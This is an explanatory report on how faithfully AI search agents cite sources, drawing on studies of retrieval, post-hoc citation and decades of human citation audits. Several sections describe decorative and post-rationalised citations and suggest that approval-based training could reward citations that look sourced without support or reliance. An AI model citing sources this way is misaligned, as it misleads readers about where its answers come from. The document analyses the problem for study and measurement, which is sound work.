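# Measuring whether AI search agents cite sources faithfully or decoratively

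## What a citation in an AI answer promises

A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search engine, reads what comes back and writes an answer with citations. In principle, the citations let a reader check the answer against its sources. A citation that looks good can still fail in two ways. The cited page may not support the sentence, or the model may never have used the page. Researchers measure these two failures with different methods, and some now ask whether the way developers train the models makes the failures more common.

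Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool* includes an example of its model Claude searching the web. The model sends the query "claude shannon birth date", receives the Wikipedia article on the mathematician Claude Shannon, and writes, "Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan." A citation links the sentence to the article.

Most readers will infer three things from a citation: the source exists, it backs the sentence, and the model got the sentence from it. Existence is the simplest of these. Support means that someone who reads the source would find that it backs the claim. A claim is one checkable statement, with the context needed to understand it. Reliance means that the source causally affected what the model wrote.

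Wikipedia does have an article on Shannon. The citation's extract, which is limited to 150 characters, supports only part of the claim in the example, because it gives Shannon's dates and professions but not his birthplace. The article may well name Petoskey further down, but a reader has to open it to find out. The response also doesn't show whether the model relied on the article. A large model has probably memorised Shannon's birthday, and Anthropic lists established facts among the things Claude normally answers without searching. The model may have taken the date from the page, or it might have written the same date whatever the search returned.

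Few readers check the citations in an AI answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a website that returned ChatGPT answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got random links from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10 percent. Citations raised the trust that participants reported, even when the links were random, although random links raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The site found the relevant links by feeding ChatGPT's finished answer into Google, so even those links played no part in producing the answer.

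These were paid volunteers in March 2024 with little at stake, but ordinary browsing looks similar. The Pew Research Center tracked the searches of 900 US adults in March 2025, and The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports how often they clicked the sources inside Google's AI-written search summaries.

### From query to citation marker

To produce a cited answer, the model first determines whether a search would help and, if so, writes one or more queries. The search engine returns pages or passages, and the system adds them to the model's context, the text available to the model as it writes the answer. Engineers call this general method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. At some point in the process, the system also links parts of the answer to sources. Google, for example, returns its Gemini model's answer with a separate list that links each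 cited part, by its start and end position, to one or more web pages. The developer's program turns that list into the citation numbers a reader sees.

This set-up solves much of the existence problem, because a system can restrict its citation markers to pages it has retrieved. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) associate fabricated citations, which point to works or pages that do not exist, mainly with models that have no retrieval component, such as early versions of ChatGPT. They also consider such citations relatively easy to spot. Support and reliance are harder problems, and reliance depends heavily on when the system chooses the citation.

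*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that produce text and citations in one pass from systems that draft first and add citations in a separate step. Commercial products use both methods. The AI company Cohere lets developers choose between them for streamed answers, according to its *RAG Citations*. In "fast" mode the model cites as it writes, and in "accurate" mode, the default, it finishes the answer before adding citations. In the research product described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent and its helpers search and compile a report, and then a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report and the documents to work out where citations belong.

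A citation added after a sentence is written cannot show that the model relied on the cited page. The citing step compares the finished sentence with the available pages and picks one that fits. If one model copied the sentence from a page and another recalled it from training, both would get the same citation.

Wallat and colleagues call such citations "unfaithful to the model by design". That is right for a system that looks for sources only after it has written the answer, since the model never saw them while writing. It is slightly too strong for a system that retrieves sources first, writes, and attaches citations later, because the model may have used the cited page, even though the citation gives no evidence that it did. Retrieving first is the most common arrangement in the research literature. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed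 134 papers and found that 58 percent of the approaches using outside evidence retrieve it before writing and 18 percent only after. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents.

The argument assumes that the citing step uses only text, but some methods use more. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes after-the-fact techniques that trace sources through the model's hidden states or attention patterns, which are records of the computation that produced the sentence. These techniques can provide evidence about whether the model relied on a source, but they require extra computation. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) also aims to identify the sources that contributed to a text, but without access to the model's internals. Its method takes the finished text and builds a program that could have produced it from the documents, though the text may have been produced another way.

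When a model cites sources as it writes, it may be relying on them, but this isn't guaranteed. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as it answered one-fact questions. They ran each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and copied pieces of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which pieces controlled the citation. In one example, the document reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asks for Uganda's capital. Although the question was identical in both runs, swapping the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The representation at the point where the model writes its answer, where one would expect what it read to affect what it cites, was not among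 the most decisive parts. van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite depends heavily on a shallow cue, the presence of the same name in the question and the document. They tested one small model with very short documents, and larger search agents may work differently.

Developers also have a reason to prefer adding citations after the answer is written. In a human evaluation by Saxena and colleagues, which mostly used the same small Llama model, the cited evidence backed every claim in 78 percent of answers with citations added later, against 69 percent of answers with citations written in one pass. The share of answers with citations that were fabricated or pointed outside the reference collection was also a little lower, at 37 percent against 41. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards as the first choice for high-stakes uses. These measures cover only whether the sources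 exist and support the claims. The rubric that Anthropic describes for its research system also covers whether cited sources match the claims, and has no item on whether the model used them. A team that optimises for such scores may well choose to add citations afterwards, even though that method cannot show that the model relied on the sources.

### When a citation is faithful

Wallat and colleagues give a definition that joins support and reliance. Let *A* = {*a*₁, *a*₂, …} be the documents the model has retrieved. Let *s* be a statement in the answer and *c* the claim that underlies it. The citation (*s*, *aⱼ*), which attaches document *aⱼ* to statement *s*, is faithful if

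1. *aⱼ* ∈ *A*: the document is among those the model retrieved;
2. *aⱼ* supports *c*; and
3. *aⱼ* has a causal impact on *c*.

The difference between the statement *s* and the claim *c* matters in practice. In an answer about the biggest penguin, the model may attach a citation to the single word "tallest". No document can support that word alone, but a document can support or fail to support the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the earlier version of the definition, which applied both tests to the statement itself.

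Many papers use "faithful" to mean only that the source supports the claim, while others call this "citation correctness". A decorative citation makes an answer look sourced, but the source either doesn't support the claim or wasn't used to produce it. One kind is the post-rationalised citation, which is added after the model has already arrived at the claim without using the source.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the definition with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model answers Berlin and adds a citation. Support and reliance can then combine in four ways:

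| What the model cites, and why | Support | Reliance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page stating that Berlin is the capital, from which it took the answer | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| The same page, found to match an answer it already had in memory | Yes | No | Decorative: lacks reliance |
| A page stating that Bonn is no longer the capital, which it used on the way to the answer | No | Yes | Decorative: lacks support |
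| A page on Berlin's nightlife, because the word "Berlin" occurs in it | No | No | Decorative: lacks both |

The top two rows produce the same sentence with the same link, so reading the page can't distinguish them. Even vendors overlook this. Cohere's *Documents and Citations* says that citations show a developer "which documents the model relied upon", but its evidence is a reply about emperor penguins that agrees with the supplied documents. A model could easily have produced the same facts from memory.

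Causal impact is also hard to establish when a model both remembers a fact and reads it. If someone deletes the page about Berlin, the answer will still be Berlin, but that does not prove the page played no part the first time. Wallat and colleagues allow for this by requiring that, when the relevant information in a cited document is altered, the model either writes something different or reaches the same statement by another route, such as a different document or its own memory. An unchanged answer is therefore compatible with reliance on the document, and only tracing how the model reached that answer would settle the matter. They judge current techniques insufficient to test this directly. Their experiment instead tests a different necessary condition, that adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations as long as the answer stays the same.

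Whether the model relied on a cited page hardly matters to a reader who opens the page and understands it, because that reader has verified the claim. But most readers do not open the page, and in law or medicine many could not judge it if they did. They use the citation as a sign of where the answer came from and trust the answer about as much as they trust the source. That inference is unsound when the citation is post-rationalised, because the model was going to make the claim anyway and then found a page that supported it. Such pages are easy to find for a common belief, even an outdated one, and the reader can end up not seeing the pages that contradict it.

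### What training rewards

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further on judgements of its answers. In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they like better, and training makes answers like the winners more likely. Raters cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers often fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score *r*. A standard formula ties the scores to the raters' choices:

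P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

The bigger the gap between two answers' scores, the more confidently the reward model predicts which one a rater will choose. The language model then writes new answers, and training strengthens whatever raises their score. The formula contains no term for truth or for sources. If raters pick the answer with more links without opening them, the reward model will learn to give points for links.

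Many research teams train search agents on a simpler, answer-only reward, which depends on whether the final answer is right, not on its citations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives the reward for one well-known agent, Search-R1, as *r* = EM(*a*_pred, *a*_gt), where EM (exact match) is 1 if the predicted answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) questions the assumption that rewarding final answers also teaches an agent to search well. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) objects that these rewards miss shortcuts and hallucinations. A lucky guess earns as much as an answer built on evidence, so the paper proposes an additional reward for well-grounded reasoning, which only runs with a correct answer can earn.

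Preference training can push a model towards decorative citations if raters like them. An answer-only reward puts no direct pressure on citations, because an answer earns the same reward whether its citations are perfect, bad or missing. A model might still learn to cite faithfully as a by-product of learning to answer correctly, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026) set out to test this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*.

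Training may teach models to add citations that win approval whether or not the source supports the claim. A high rate of bad citations would not prove this, because a model can also cite badly if it misread a page, if a later citation step matched the wrong passage, or if it already cited that way before it was rewarded. Showing it would require evidence that raters favour cited answers even when the sources don't support the claims, that the reward reflects this preference, and that the model's citations change to match it during training.

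A model can cite sources decoratively without deceiving anyone deliberately. To deceive, it would have to represent that a page does not support its claim and cite the page to make the reader believe that it does. Training on approval can produce decorative citations without any such representation, because answers with links scored higher. The name-matching that van Dort and Heuss found in Llama would also produce them without involving the reader's beliefs.

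## How scientific citations are audited and classified

Researchers were checking citations against their sources long before language models wrote any. In 1985, De Lacey and two colleagues examined 300 references in medical journals and found that 15 percent misreported the cited work. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, think this was probably the first study of its kind. Dozens have followed, most of them in medicine. These studies measure only whether the cited work supports the claim, but their reviewers know the field and read the cited papers, so the studies are a natural model for auditing search agents.

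Auditors distinguish citation errors from quotation errors. A citation error is a mistake in the bibliographic details, such as a wrong year or a misspelt name. A quotation error is a reference that fails to support the statement citing it, a definition that *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2024) takes from earlier audits. The statement need not contain quotation marks. The two kinds of error can overlap. If the numbering of a reference list slips by one, the statements in the text point to the wrong papers, and an auditor sees a string of quotation errors.

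### How an audit works

A typical audit has six steps.

1. **Sample the articles.** The auditors choose a field, a period and a set of journals, usually by hand. Of the 15 audits at the centre of Mogull (2017), *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, only one drew its journals at random.
2. **Sample the references.** They draw entries from the articles' reference lists, usually at random, and find where the text cites them. De Lacey and colleagues worked the other way round and drew citing passages directly from the text.
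3. **Obtain the cited work.** If they cannot trace it, they drop it from the count.
4. **Compare.** Two raters, ideally working independently, read the citing passage and the cited work and decide whether the work backs the statement.
5. **Grade the error.** Most audits separate major errors from minor ones.
6. **Report agreement.** The raters settle their differences by discussion and state how often they agreed beforehand.

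Of the 28 citation audits that Jergas and Baethge reviewed in 2015, 25 used some kind of random sampling, but only 15 had two or more independent raters.

The third step, dropping untraceable references, is sensible when the usual cause is a typing mistake. But if an auditor applied the same rule to a language model's answers, the error rate would exclude every fabricated citation.

The comparison is also hard because a citation rarely marks which words it supports. Zhang and Abernethy describe a sentence with data from South China, Greenland and Svalbard whose reference covers only South China. The citation is correct because the article cites the reference only for the South China data, but a checker that treats the whole sentence as the claim will penalize it.

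Raters must also decide how literally to read a statement. Suppose an article states that psychiatrists have long debated some question, and then cites three papers. Read literally, the statement needs a source reporting that the debate is long-standing. In an earlier audit that Baethge co-wrote, the raters accepted papers that were only examples of the debate, and Jergas and Baethge believe most other auditors do the same.

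A 1985 audit by De Lacey and colleagues set the pattern for grading quotation errors. It reserved the worse grade for quotations "seriously misrepresenting or bearing no resemblance to the original source". The lesser grade covered quotations that could mislead without fundamentally altering the source's meaning. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, repeat an example of each from the audit. In the major error, an article asserted that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that did not mention the condition. In the minor error, another article referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

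Many auditors also use a category called "secondary error", for citations to a work that only repeats a finding from another source. For example, an article might cite a review for a figure that the review took from an original study. A reader who follows the reference doesn't find the evidence there, and the researchers who produced it get no credit.

Auditors usually express agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

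κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Only seven of the 46 audits in the 2025 review reported a kappa. These averaged 0.73, which by convention is good agreement.

Suppose, for example, that two raters each flag 17 percent of quotations as wrong. They would agree by chance on 0.17² + 0.83², or about 72 percent of cases. A kappa of 0.73 then means that they agree on about 92 percent and differ on 8 percent, so they dispute almost half as many quotations as each of them flags. Minor errors seem to cause much of the disagreement. Jergas and Baethge found only one audit with separate figures for the two grades of error, and its kappa for minor errors was 0.26.

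### How often scientists misreport their sources

The Baethge and Jergas review, the largest summary of this work, pools 46 audits published between 1985 and 2024. Together, the audits examined 32,074 quotations, meaning places where an article's text cites a source.

| Type of error | Audits | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
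| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

Roughly one quotation in six is wrong in some way, and one in twelve or thirteen has no support in its source. The three types of error add up to more than the total because each row pools a different set of audits. In a 2020 audit of citations to psychiatric articles, Baethge judged 21 percent of the wrong quotations highly important to the citing paper's message and only 5 percent negligible.

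The confidence interval shows where the average across audits probably lies, and it is fairly narrow. The prediction interval shows where the result of one new audit would probably fall, and it is much wider. A competent team that picked a new set of journals could find errors in anywhere from 5 to 46 percent of quotations. This range makes 16.9 percent a poor benchmark for AI. If a search agent had an error rate of 12 percent, that would not show that it cites better than medical researchers do, unless the same raters had applied the same rules to both.

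Some of the spread in error rates probably comes from the choice of journals. Mogull compares two audits of orthopaedic journals, sampled only a year or two apart, with error rates of 34.2 and 17.9 percent. Two journals appeared in both audits, and their error rates nearly matched: 22.8 and 20.0 percent for one, 15.8 and 16.2 percent for the other. Baethge and Jergas found that neither the quality of the audit nor the medical specialty predicted the total error rate, and that journals with a higher impact factor had only slightly lower error rates.

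They also found no improvement over time. The fitted trend was −0.002 a year on the log-odds scale, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.02. Over the 38 years that the audited quotations span, that interval allows the odds of an error to have fallen by about two thirds or to have doubled, so the result doesn't prove that the rate was constant. It does rule out an improvement large enough to have eliminated the problem.

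### Errors per reference and errors per quotation

In their 2015 review, the same two researchers had put the total error rate at 25.4 percent. Almost all of the drop to 16.9 percent comes from a change in the denominator.

An article lists each reference once and may cite it several times. Many auditors counted the wrong quotations in the text and then divided by the number of references in their sample. Take an article with 100 references that it cites 156 times, and suppose that 25 of those 156 quotations are wrong. Then

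- errors per reference = 25 / 100 = 25%;
- errors per quotation = 25 / 156 = 16%.

Only the second is a true percentage. The first could in principle exceed 100, because one article in Mogull's material cited a single reference 13 times.

The ratio of 1.56 in this example is the average that Baethge and Jergas calculated from 14 studies that reported both the number of references and the number of quotations. For 22 of their 46 audits, they had only the number of references, so they used that average to estimate the number of quotations. When they applied the same method to the 28 audits from 2015, the earlier figure of 25.4 percent fell to 17.0 percent.

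The old figure of one wrong reference in four is still cited, and sometimes misreported, even in research on quotation errors. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, give it as the share of medical articles that contain a quotation error, when it is the share of references. If one reference in four were wrong, nearly every article of normal length would contain an error.

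Mogull had calculated a lower error rate in 2017 by a different method. The 15 audits he reviewed found 804 errors, which is 24.1 percent of the 3,337 references checked but 14.5 percent of an estimated 5,535 quotations. He also made two choices that the other reviews did not. He kept only audits meant to represent medicine or one of its specialties, leaving out studies of a single journal. Including the narrower studies changed the rate only slightly, to 14.2 percent. He also excluded secondary citations as far as the data allowed, reasoning that a review article may well repeat a finding accurately, and reported their error rate separately as 10.4 percent. Mogull attributes most of the difference from earlier reviews to dividing by quotations instead of references.

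Both recalculations assume that the auditors checked every quotation of each reference they sampled, but many may have checked only some or recorded only one result per reference. Of ten such audits in Mogull's set, four reported the most serious error for each reference, one reported the least serious, one reported the first quotation, and four did not explain their choice. If an auditor checked only the first quotation, the number of references is the correct denominator, and a larger one makes the error rate too low.

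The 2025 data may show some overcorrection of this kind. Audits with an estimated denominator averaged 12.7 percent, against 21.5 percent for those that needed no estimate. Baethge and Jergas take this as a sign that their overall figure is conservative, which seems right, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Mogull suspects that his own figure is too high, because auditors who record only the worst quotation of each reference will find more errors. But those auditors also miss any second wrong quotation of the same reference, and dividing that undercount by the larger denominator lowers the rate.

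The estimate for major errors is more reliable. Mogull counted 521, or 9.4 percent of quotations, close to the 8.0 percent in the 2025 review. The two reviews differ mainly in what else they count. Baethge and Jergas recommend that future audits check all quotations of a sampled reference, or at least state how many were checked, and allow more than one error to be recorded per quotation. This advice also applies to AI answers, which often cite the same page several times.

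### Audits outside medicine

Other fields report similar totals, though the totals can hide different things. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found a total error rate of 25 percent. The sample came in equal parts from five prestigious journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. According to Times Higher Education, the 25 percent breaks down as follows:

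- 8.5 percent of citations were unsubstantiated;
- 3.6 percent were partially unsubstantiated, with a minor error;
- 12.9 percent were "impossible to substantiate".

The last group includes articles whose whole methods section is one sentence stating that the authors followed the methods of another paper. The cited paper cannot show that anyone later followed its methods. This is a fault in the writing, but it does not misrepresent the source. Without that group, the rate is 12.1 percent, less than half the headline figure and a little below the medical average.

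Cumberledge also worked on a later audit of five leading history journals, which found that 24.27 percent of citations did not substantiate the claims they were cited for, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*.

*How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025) used cited authors instead of outside raters to judge citations. The researchers emailed authors in all disciplines a real passage citing one of their papers, and 2,648 replied. Of these, 16.6 percent did not consider the citation appropriate. Differences between disciplines were not statistically significant, so the researchers suggested that differences in method may explain much of the variation between earlier audits. Only about 2 percent of those invited replied, partly because spam filters blocked the emails, so the similarity to the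 16.9 percent in medicine may be partly luck.

When the survey asked authors how far their article supported the statement, 62.4 percent said fully, 29.5 percent said partially, 6.5 percent said it was unrelated, and 1.6 percent said it contradicted the statement. The error rate is therefore 37.6 percent if partial support counts as an error and 8.1 percent if it doesn't. Authors are often lenient. Among those who thought the citation oversimplified their work, 43.7 percent still called it appropriate.

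### From two grades to nine categories

Classifying errors as major or minor shows how serious they are but not what went wrong. In a major error, the source may contradict the claim, cover the right topic without supporting the claim, or have nothing to do with it. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) traces the move from two-category schemes in 1987 and 1990 to finer ones in recent years. Much of the recent interest comes from researchers who want to detect the errors automatically and therefore need labelled examples.

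Sarol and colleagues divided citation errors in biomedical papers into seven types. They had five life-science students label 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited articles. For each citation, a student read the citing paragraph, looked for the relevant passages in the full text of the cited article and chose a label. If several labels applied, the student used the most serious one.

The traditional grades roughly overlap with these seven types and with the categories of VeriCite, a dataset from November 2026, as shown below. The percentages are shares of all the citations that Sarol and colleagues labelled.

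| What is wrong | Traditional grade | Sarol and colleagues | VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source contradicts the claim | Major | Contradict (3.0%) | Opposite |
| The source is relevant but does not back all of the claim | Major | Not substantiate (7.9%) | Partial Evidence or No Evidence |
| The source has nothing to do with the claim | Major | Irrelevant (7.1%) | No Evidence |
| The claim oversimplifies or stretches the finding | Minor | Oversimplify (3.6%) | Over-Generalization |
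| A number is wrong | Usually minor | Misquote (1.2%) | Numeric Error |
| The source only repeats another work | Secondary | Indirect (2.7%) | None |
| It is unclear what the citation is there to back | None | Etiquette (13.6%) | None |

Of the citations, 39.2 percent had an error, more than twice the medical average. The biggest reason for the high rate is the "etiquette" error, a category introduced by Sarol and colleagues. It often applies where an article cites several papers at once and a reader can't tell what each one contributes. Without this category, the rate is 25.6 percent. The sample was also unusual because it favoured papers that cited the same article repeatedly.

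The students found the labels hard to apply. Their average kappa for the accuracy labels was 0.18 in the first round and 0.31 in the second, far below the 0.73 in the medical audits. Sarol and colleagues reconciled or double-checked every label afterwards, which makes the data more consistent, but the boundary between "oversimplify" (a minor error) and "not substantiate" (a major one) is still just as subjective.

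In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went further with VeriCite and its nine categories. They also searched the published literature, including cases collected by Sarol and colleagues, for a real example of each category.

| Category | Fault | Claim in the citing article | Content of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric Error | Changes a key figure | 32% of eligible patients drop out before HIV treatment | An average of 23%, for early deaths and drop-outs |
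| Opposite | Reverses the finding | The protein hACE2 did not appear in the gut of certain mice | In the gut, hACE2 was most abundant in the colon |
| Entity Error | Names the wrong thing | Diabetic macular oedema is a leading cause of blindness | Diabetic retinopathy is the leading cause |
| Tortured Phrase | Garbles a standard term | "device getting to know algorithms" | The standard term is "machine learning algorithms" |
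| Over-Generalization | Stretches a specific finding | New technology has a significant impact on human health | Tests of a concrete made from fly ash |
| Over-Specific | Narrows a general finding | Recent studies recommend three focus groups | A count of the groups that papers used, from 1 to 96, with no recommendation |
| Partial Evidence | Goes beyond what the source covers | High body mass raises the risk of heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer | An analysis that does not examine cancer |
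| No Evidence | Has no basis in the source | Organic materials are useful in electronic devices | A study of moth pheromones |
| Other | Fits none of the above | No published example | |

The moth paper received thousands of irrelevant citations because of a fault in the system that turns article identifiers into links, so some very bad citations don't reflect the scholarship of the people who made them.

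Some of the genuine cases fit their categories badly. The concrete study seems irrelevant to a sentence about human health. The focus-group case turns a description into a recommendation, which is a different mistake from narrowing a finding. The categories also don't measure severity. A VeriCite claim that a new dataset has 300 more annotations than an older one, when the difference is 278, counts as a Numeric Error, just as a claim that is wrong by a factor of ten does.

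These genuine cases only illustrate the scheme. The dataset's 1,453 citations come from two existing collections. One already contained distorted citations, which two researchers sorted into the categories. The other, QASPER, pairs questions and answers about papers on language processing with the passages that justify the answers. The annotators rewrote answers as correct citing sentences, distorted each sentence to fit one of the categories, and explained the error they had introduced.

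VeriCite's proportions don't show how common each error is in practice. It contains 504 correct citations and 431 with No Evidence, but only 25 with Partial Evidence, or 1.7 percent of the total. Yet nearly 30 percent of the authors whom Wakeling and colleagues surveyed said that their article only partially supported the statement citing it. A checker could do very well on VeriCite overall while failing to detect partial support, which may be the most common problem in real writing. Language models are far better at separating VeriCite's correct citations from its incorrect ones than at telling its nine categories apart.

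Agreement between the two annotators was decent, with a kappa of 0.763 on just 15 citations from the first collection and 0.634 on just 49 from the second. A machine-learning expert then reviewed the labels on which they had agreed, and confirmed 83.3 percent of them in the first sample and all of them in the second. These kappas are much higher than those of Sarol and colleagues, but the task was much easier because the VeriCite annotators were given a short passage to compare with each sentence, while the students had to find the relevant passages in a full article. Anyone auditing a search agent that cites long web pages also has to find the relevant passages.

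### What these audits miss

All of these audits start from existing citations, so they can't detect claims that should have been cited but weren't. Baethge and Jergas found no study that measured missing citations, which they consider harder to investigate. When Wakeling and colleagues invited general comments, some authors named the failure to cite relevant work as the main problem they encounter. This gap could be serious for AI answers, because an answer with one accurate citation and twenty uncited sentences would have a quotation-error rate of zero.

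The audits don't measure reliance either. A rater compares the finished paper with the source it cites, so an author who copied a reference from someone else's list without opening the source still passes if it happens to support the claim. An error doesn't prove that the author skipped the source, since people also misread papers, work in a hurry, or revise a sentence without updating its references. Researchers needed a different kind of evidence to find out whether authors had read what they cited, such as misprints that pass from one reference list to the next.

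## How researchers measured citing without reading

If several articles contain the same misprint in a reference, most of their authors probably copied it from an earlier reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury used such misprints in *Read before you cite!* (2003) to estimate that only about 20 percent of the people who cite a paper have read it. Other researchers asked authors how much the works they cited had influenced them, and a neurologist traced one medical claim through hundreds of papers. These studies are the closest human equivalent to measuring whether AI search agents rely on the sources they cite.

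### Copied misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury's main example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. About 4,300 articles had cited it, and 196 of those citations contained a misprint. The misprints took only 45 different forms, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

Let *T* be the number of citations with a misprint and *D* the number of different misprints. The first author to make each misprint may have read the original, so the method counts that author as a reader. The other *T* − *D* authors repeated an existing misprint, so they presumably copied it. The share of authors who consulted the original, *R*, is then at most about *D*/*T*.

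Suppose ten articles get the page number wrong. Six print 1811, three print 1118 and one prints 1187, so *T* = 10 and *D* = 3. Seven authors repeated someone else's mistake, so *R* is at most 3/10, or 30 percent. For the real paper, *R* is at most 45/196, or about 23 percent.

The true share could be lower, because people who copy a reference can also introduce a new misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a simple model. Each new author finds the paper in an earlier article's reference list, consults the original with probability *R*, and otherwise copies the reference. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability *M*. After *N* citations, there should be about *D* = *NM* different misprints. The total grows faster, because authors also copy old ones:

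d*T*/d*N* = *M* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *M*) × *T*/*N*

Once the share of misprinted citations has settled down, *T*/*N* = *M* / (*R* + *M* − *RM*). Eliminating *M* gives

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*) / (*N* − *D*)

which comes to 22 percent. If the share has not yet settled down, the estimate falls to 17 percent.

Fewer than 5 percent of the 4,300 citations contain a misprint. Copying can't be detected when the reference is correct, so the model depends on the assumption that authors copy correct and incorrect references equally often.

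Two authors might also make the same misprint independently. The 2003 paper puts the odds of this at one in 10,000 for a single wrong digit in a four-digit page number. That is much too low, because there are only 36 ways to get one digit wrong. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* later used odds of one in 50. At those odds, a given misprint should still appear only about four times among the 196 misprints, far fewer than 78.

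The later paper covers twelve famous physics papers. *D*/*T* ranges from 12 to 58 percent, and pooling all twelve in a simulation gives a median estimate for *R* of 18 percent. Some repeated misprints came from people repeating their own mistakes, and allowing for this raises the upper limit for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper from 23 to 29 percent. The citation database also introduced some errors, since 16 of the 88 misprinted citations the researchers looked up were correct in the original article. For less famous papers, more authors will have found the work directly, and the estimate for physics papers in general is about 33 percent.

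A more serious objection is that someone may copy a reference and still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that copying used to take as much effort as typing the details from the original, and that anyone who looked up a misprinted reference would probably have noticed the mistake. But a physicist who read the paper years ago may well copy the reference from another article. The study would count that physicist as a non-reader. It would also count as a reader someone who took the details from a reliable database without opening the paper.

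The follow-up concedes that not reading the cited papers "can not be rigorously proved", and its abstract claims only that citing authors copied 70 to 90 percent of citations from other reference lists. The evidence supports the claim about copying much better than the claim about not reading.

Copied errors of content are better evidence. The follow-up describes how the sociologists Cole and Cole introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage from a book by Ortega. Of seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, six repeated all three distortions. An author who checked the book would probably have corrected at least one. References to works that do not exist are even clearer evidence, since nobody can have read them. Harzing notes in *Myth busted* that academics have cited such articles.

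A newer method is to look for copied wording. Liu, Xu and Huang (2026) used it in *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* to find authors who had learned about a paper from an intermediate article but cited only the paper. Among about 2.1 million pairs of citations in research on a class of cancer drugs, they flagged 6,165 in which the citing sentences were similar and the two articles shared at least ten references. Three experts unanimously found a link plausible in 85 of 100 sampled pairs.

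This evidence is weaker than it seems. The experts saw only flagged pairs and said yes so often that their kappa was only 0.01. About 17 percent of all pairs had similar sentences and 1.3 percent shared ten references, so about 4,650 pairs would have met both conditions even if the conditions were unrelated. Specialists describing the same paper also often choose similar words without copying each other.

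### Perfunctory and persuasive references

Another approach is to judge from the text how much a reference matters. In 1975, Moravcsik and Murugesan classified the references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics from the journal *Physical Review*. Among other distinctions, they separated organic references, which the citing article needs, from perfunctory ones, which contribute nothing to its development. They judged 41 percent to be perfunctory.

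Chubin and Moitra soon applied a different scheme to articles in the same field and classified 20 percent of citations as perfunctory. Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978), in *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, reported tests showing that others could reproduce their classification. But even perfect agreement between readers wouldn't show what the citing author had relied on. Authors may owe a lot to a paper and mention it only in passing, or discuss at length a paper they found after finishing the work.

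Gilbert argued in *Referencing as Persuasion* (1977) that authors use references to persuade readers. They cite papers they recognise as authoritative to justify the validity, novelty and significance of their own results. This might explain why some authors cite works they hardly used. An author could settle on a claim first and then look for a respected paper to support it, which would be a human version of a post-rationalised citation. But an author who cites a paper to persuade readers may also have relied on it, because the most respected paper on a subject may be the one that taught the author most.

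### Asking authors about influence

Researchers know more than any outside reader about how they used the papers they cite. For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) emailed 63,049 researchers who had published articles in 2015 and asked each about two specific references. They received 9,380 completed surveys covering 17,154 references, mostly to papers in 15 fields. The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?"

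After the researchers excluded self-citations and the answers from an experimental group, 53.6 percent of references had a minor or very minor influence. A minor influence meant, for example, adding a sentence or two to the discussion section. Only 17.6 percent had a major influence, such as shaping the choice of a theory or method, or motivated the whole project.

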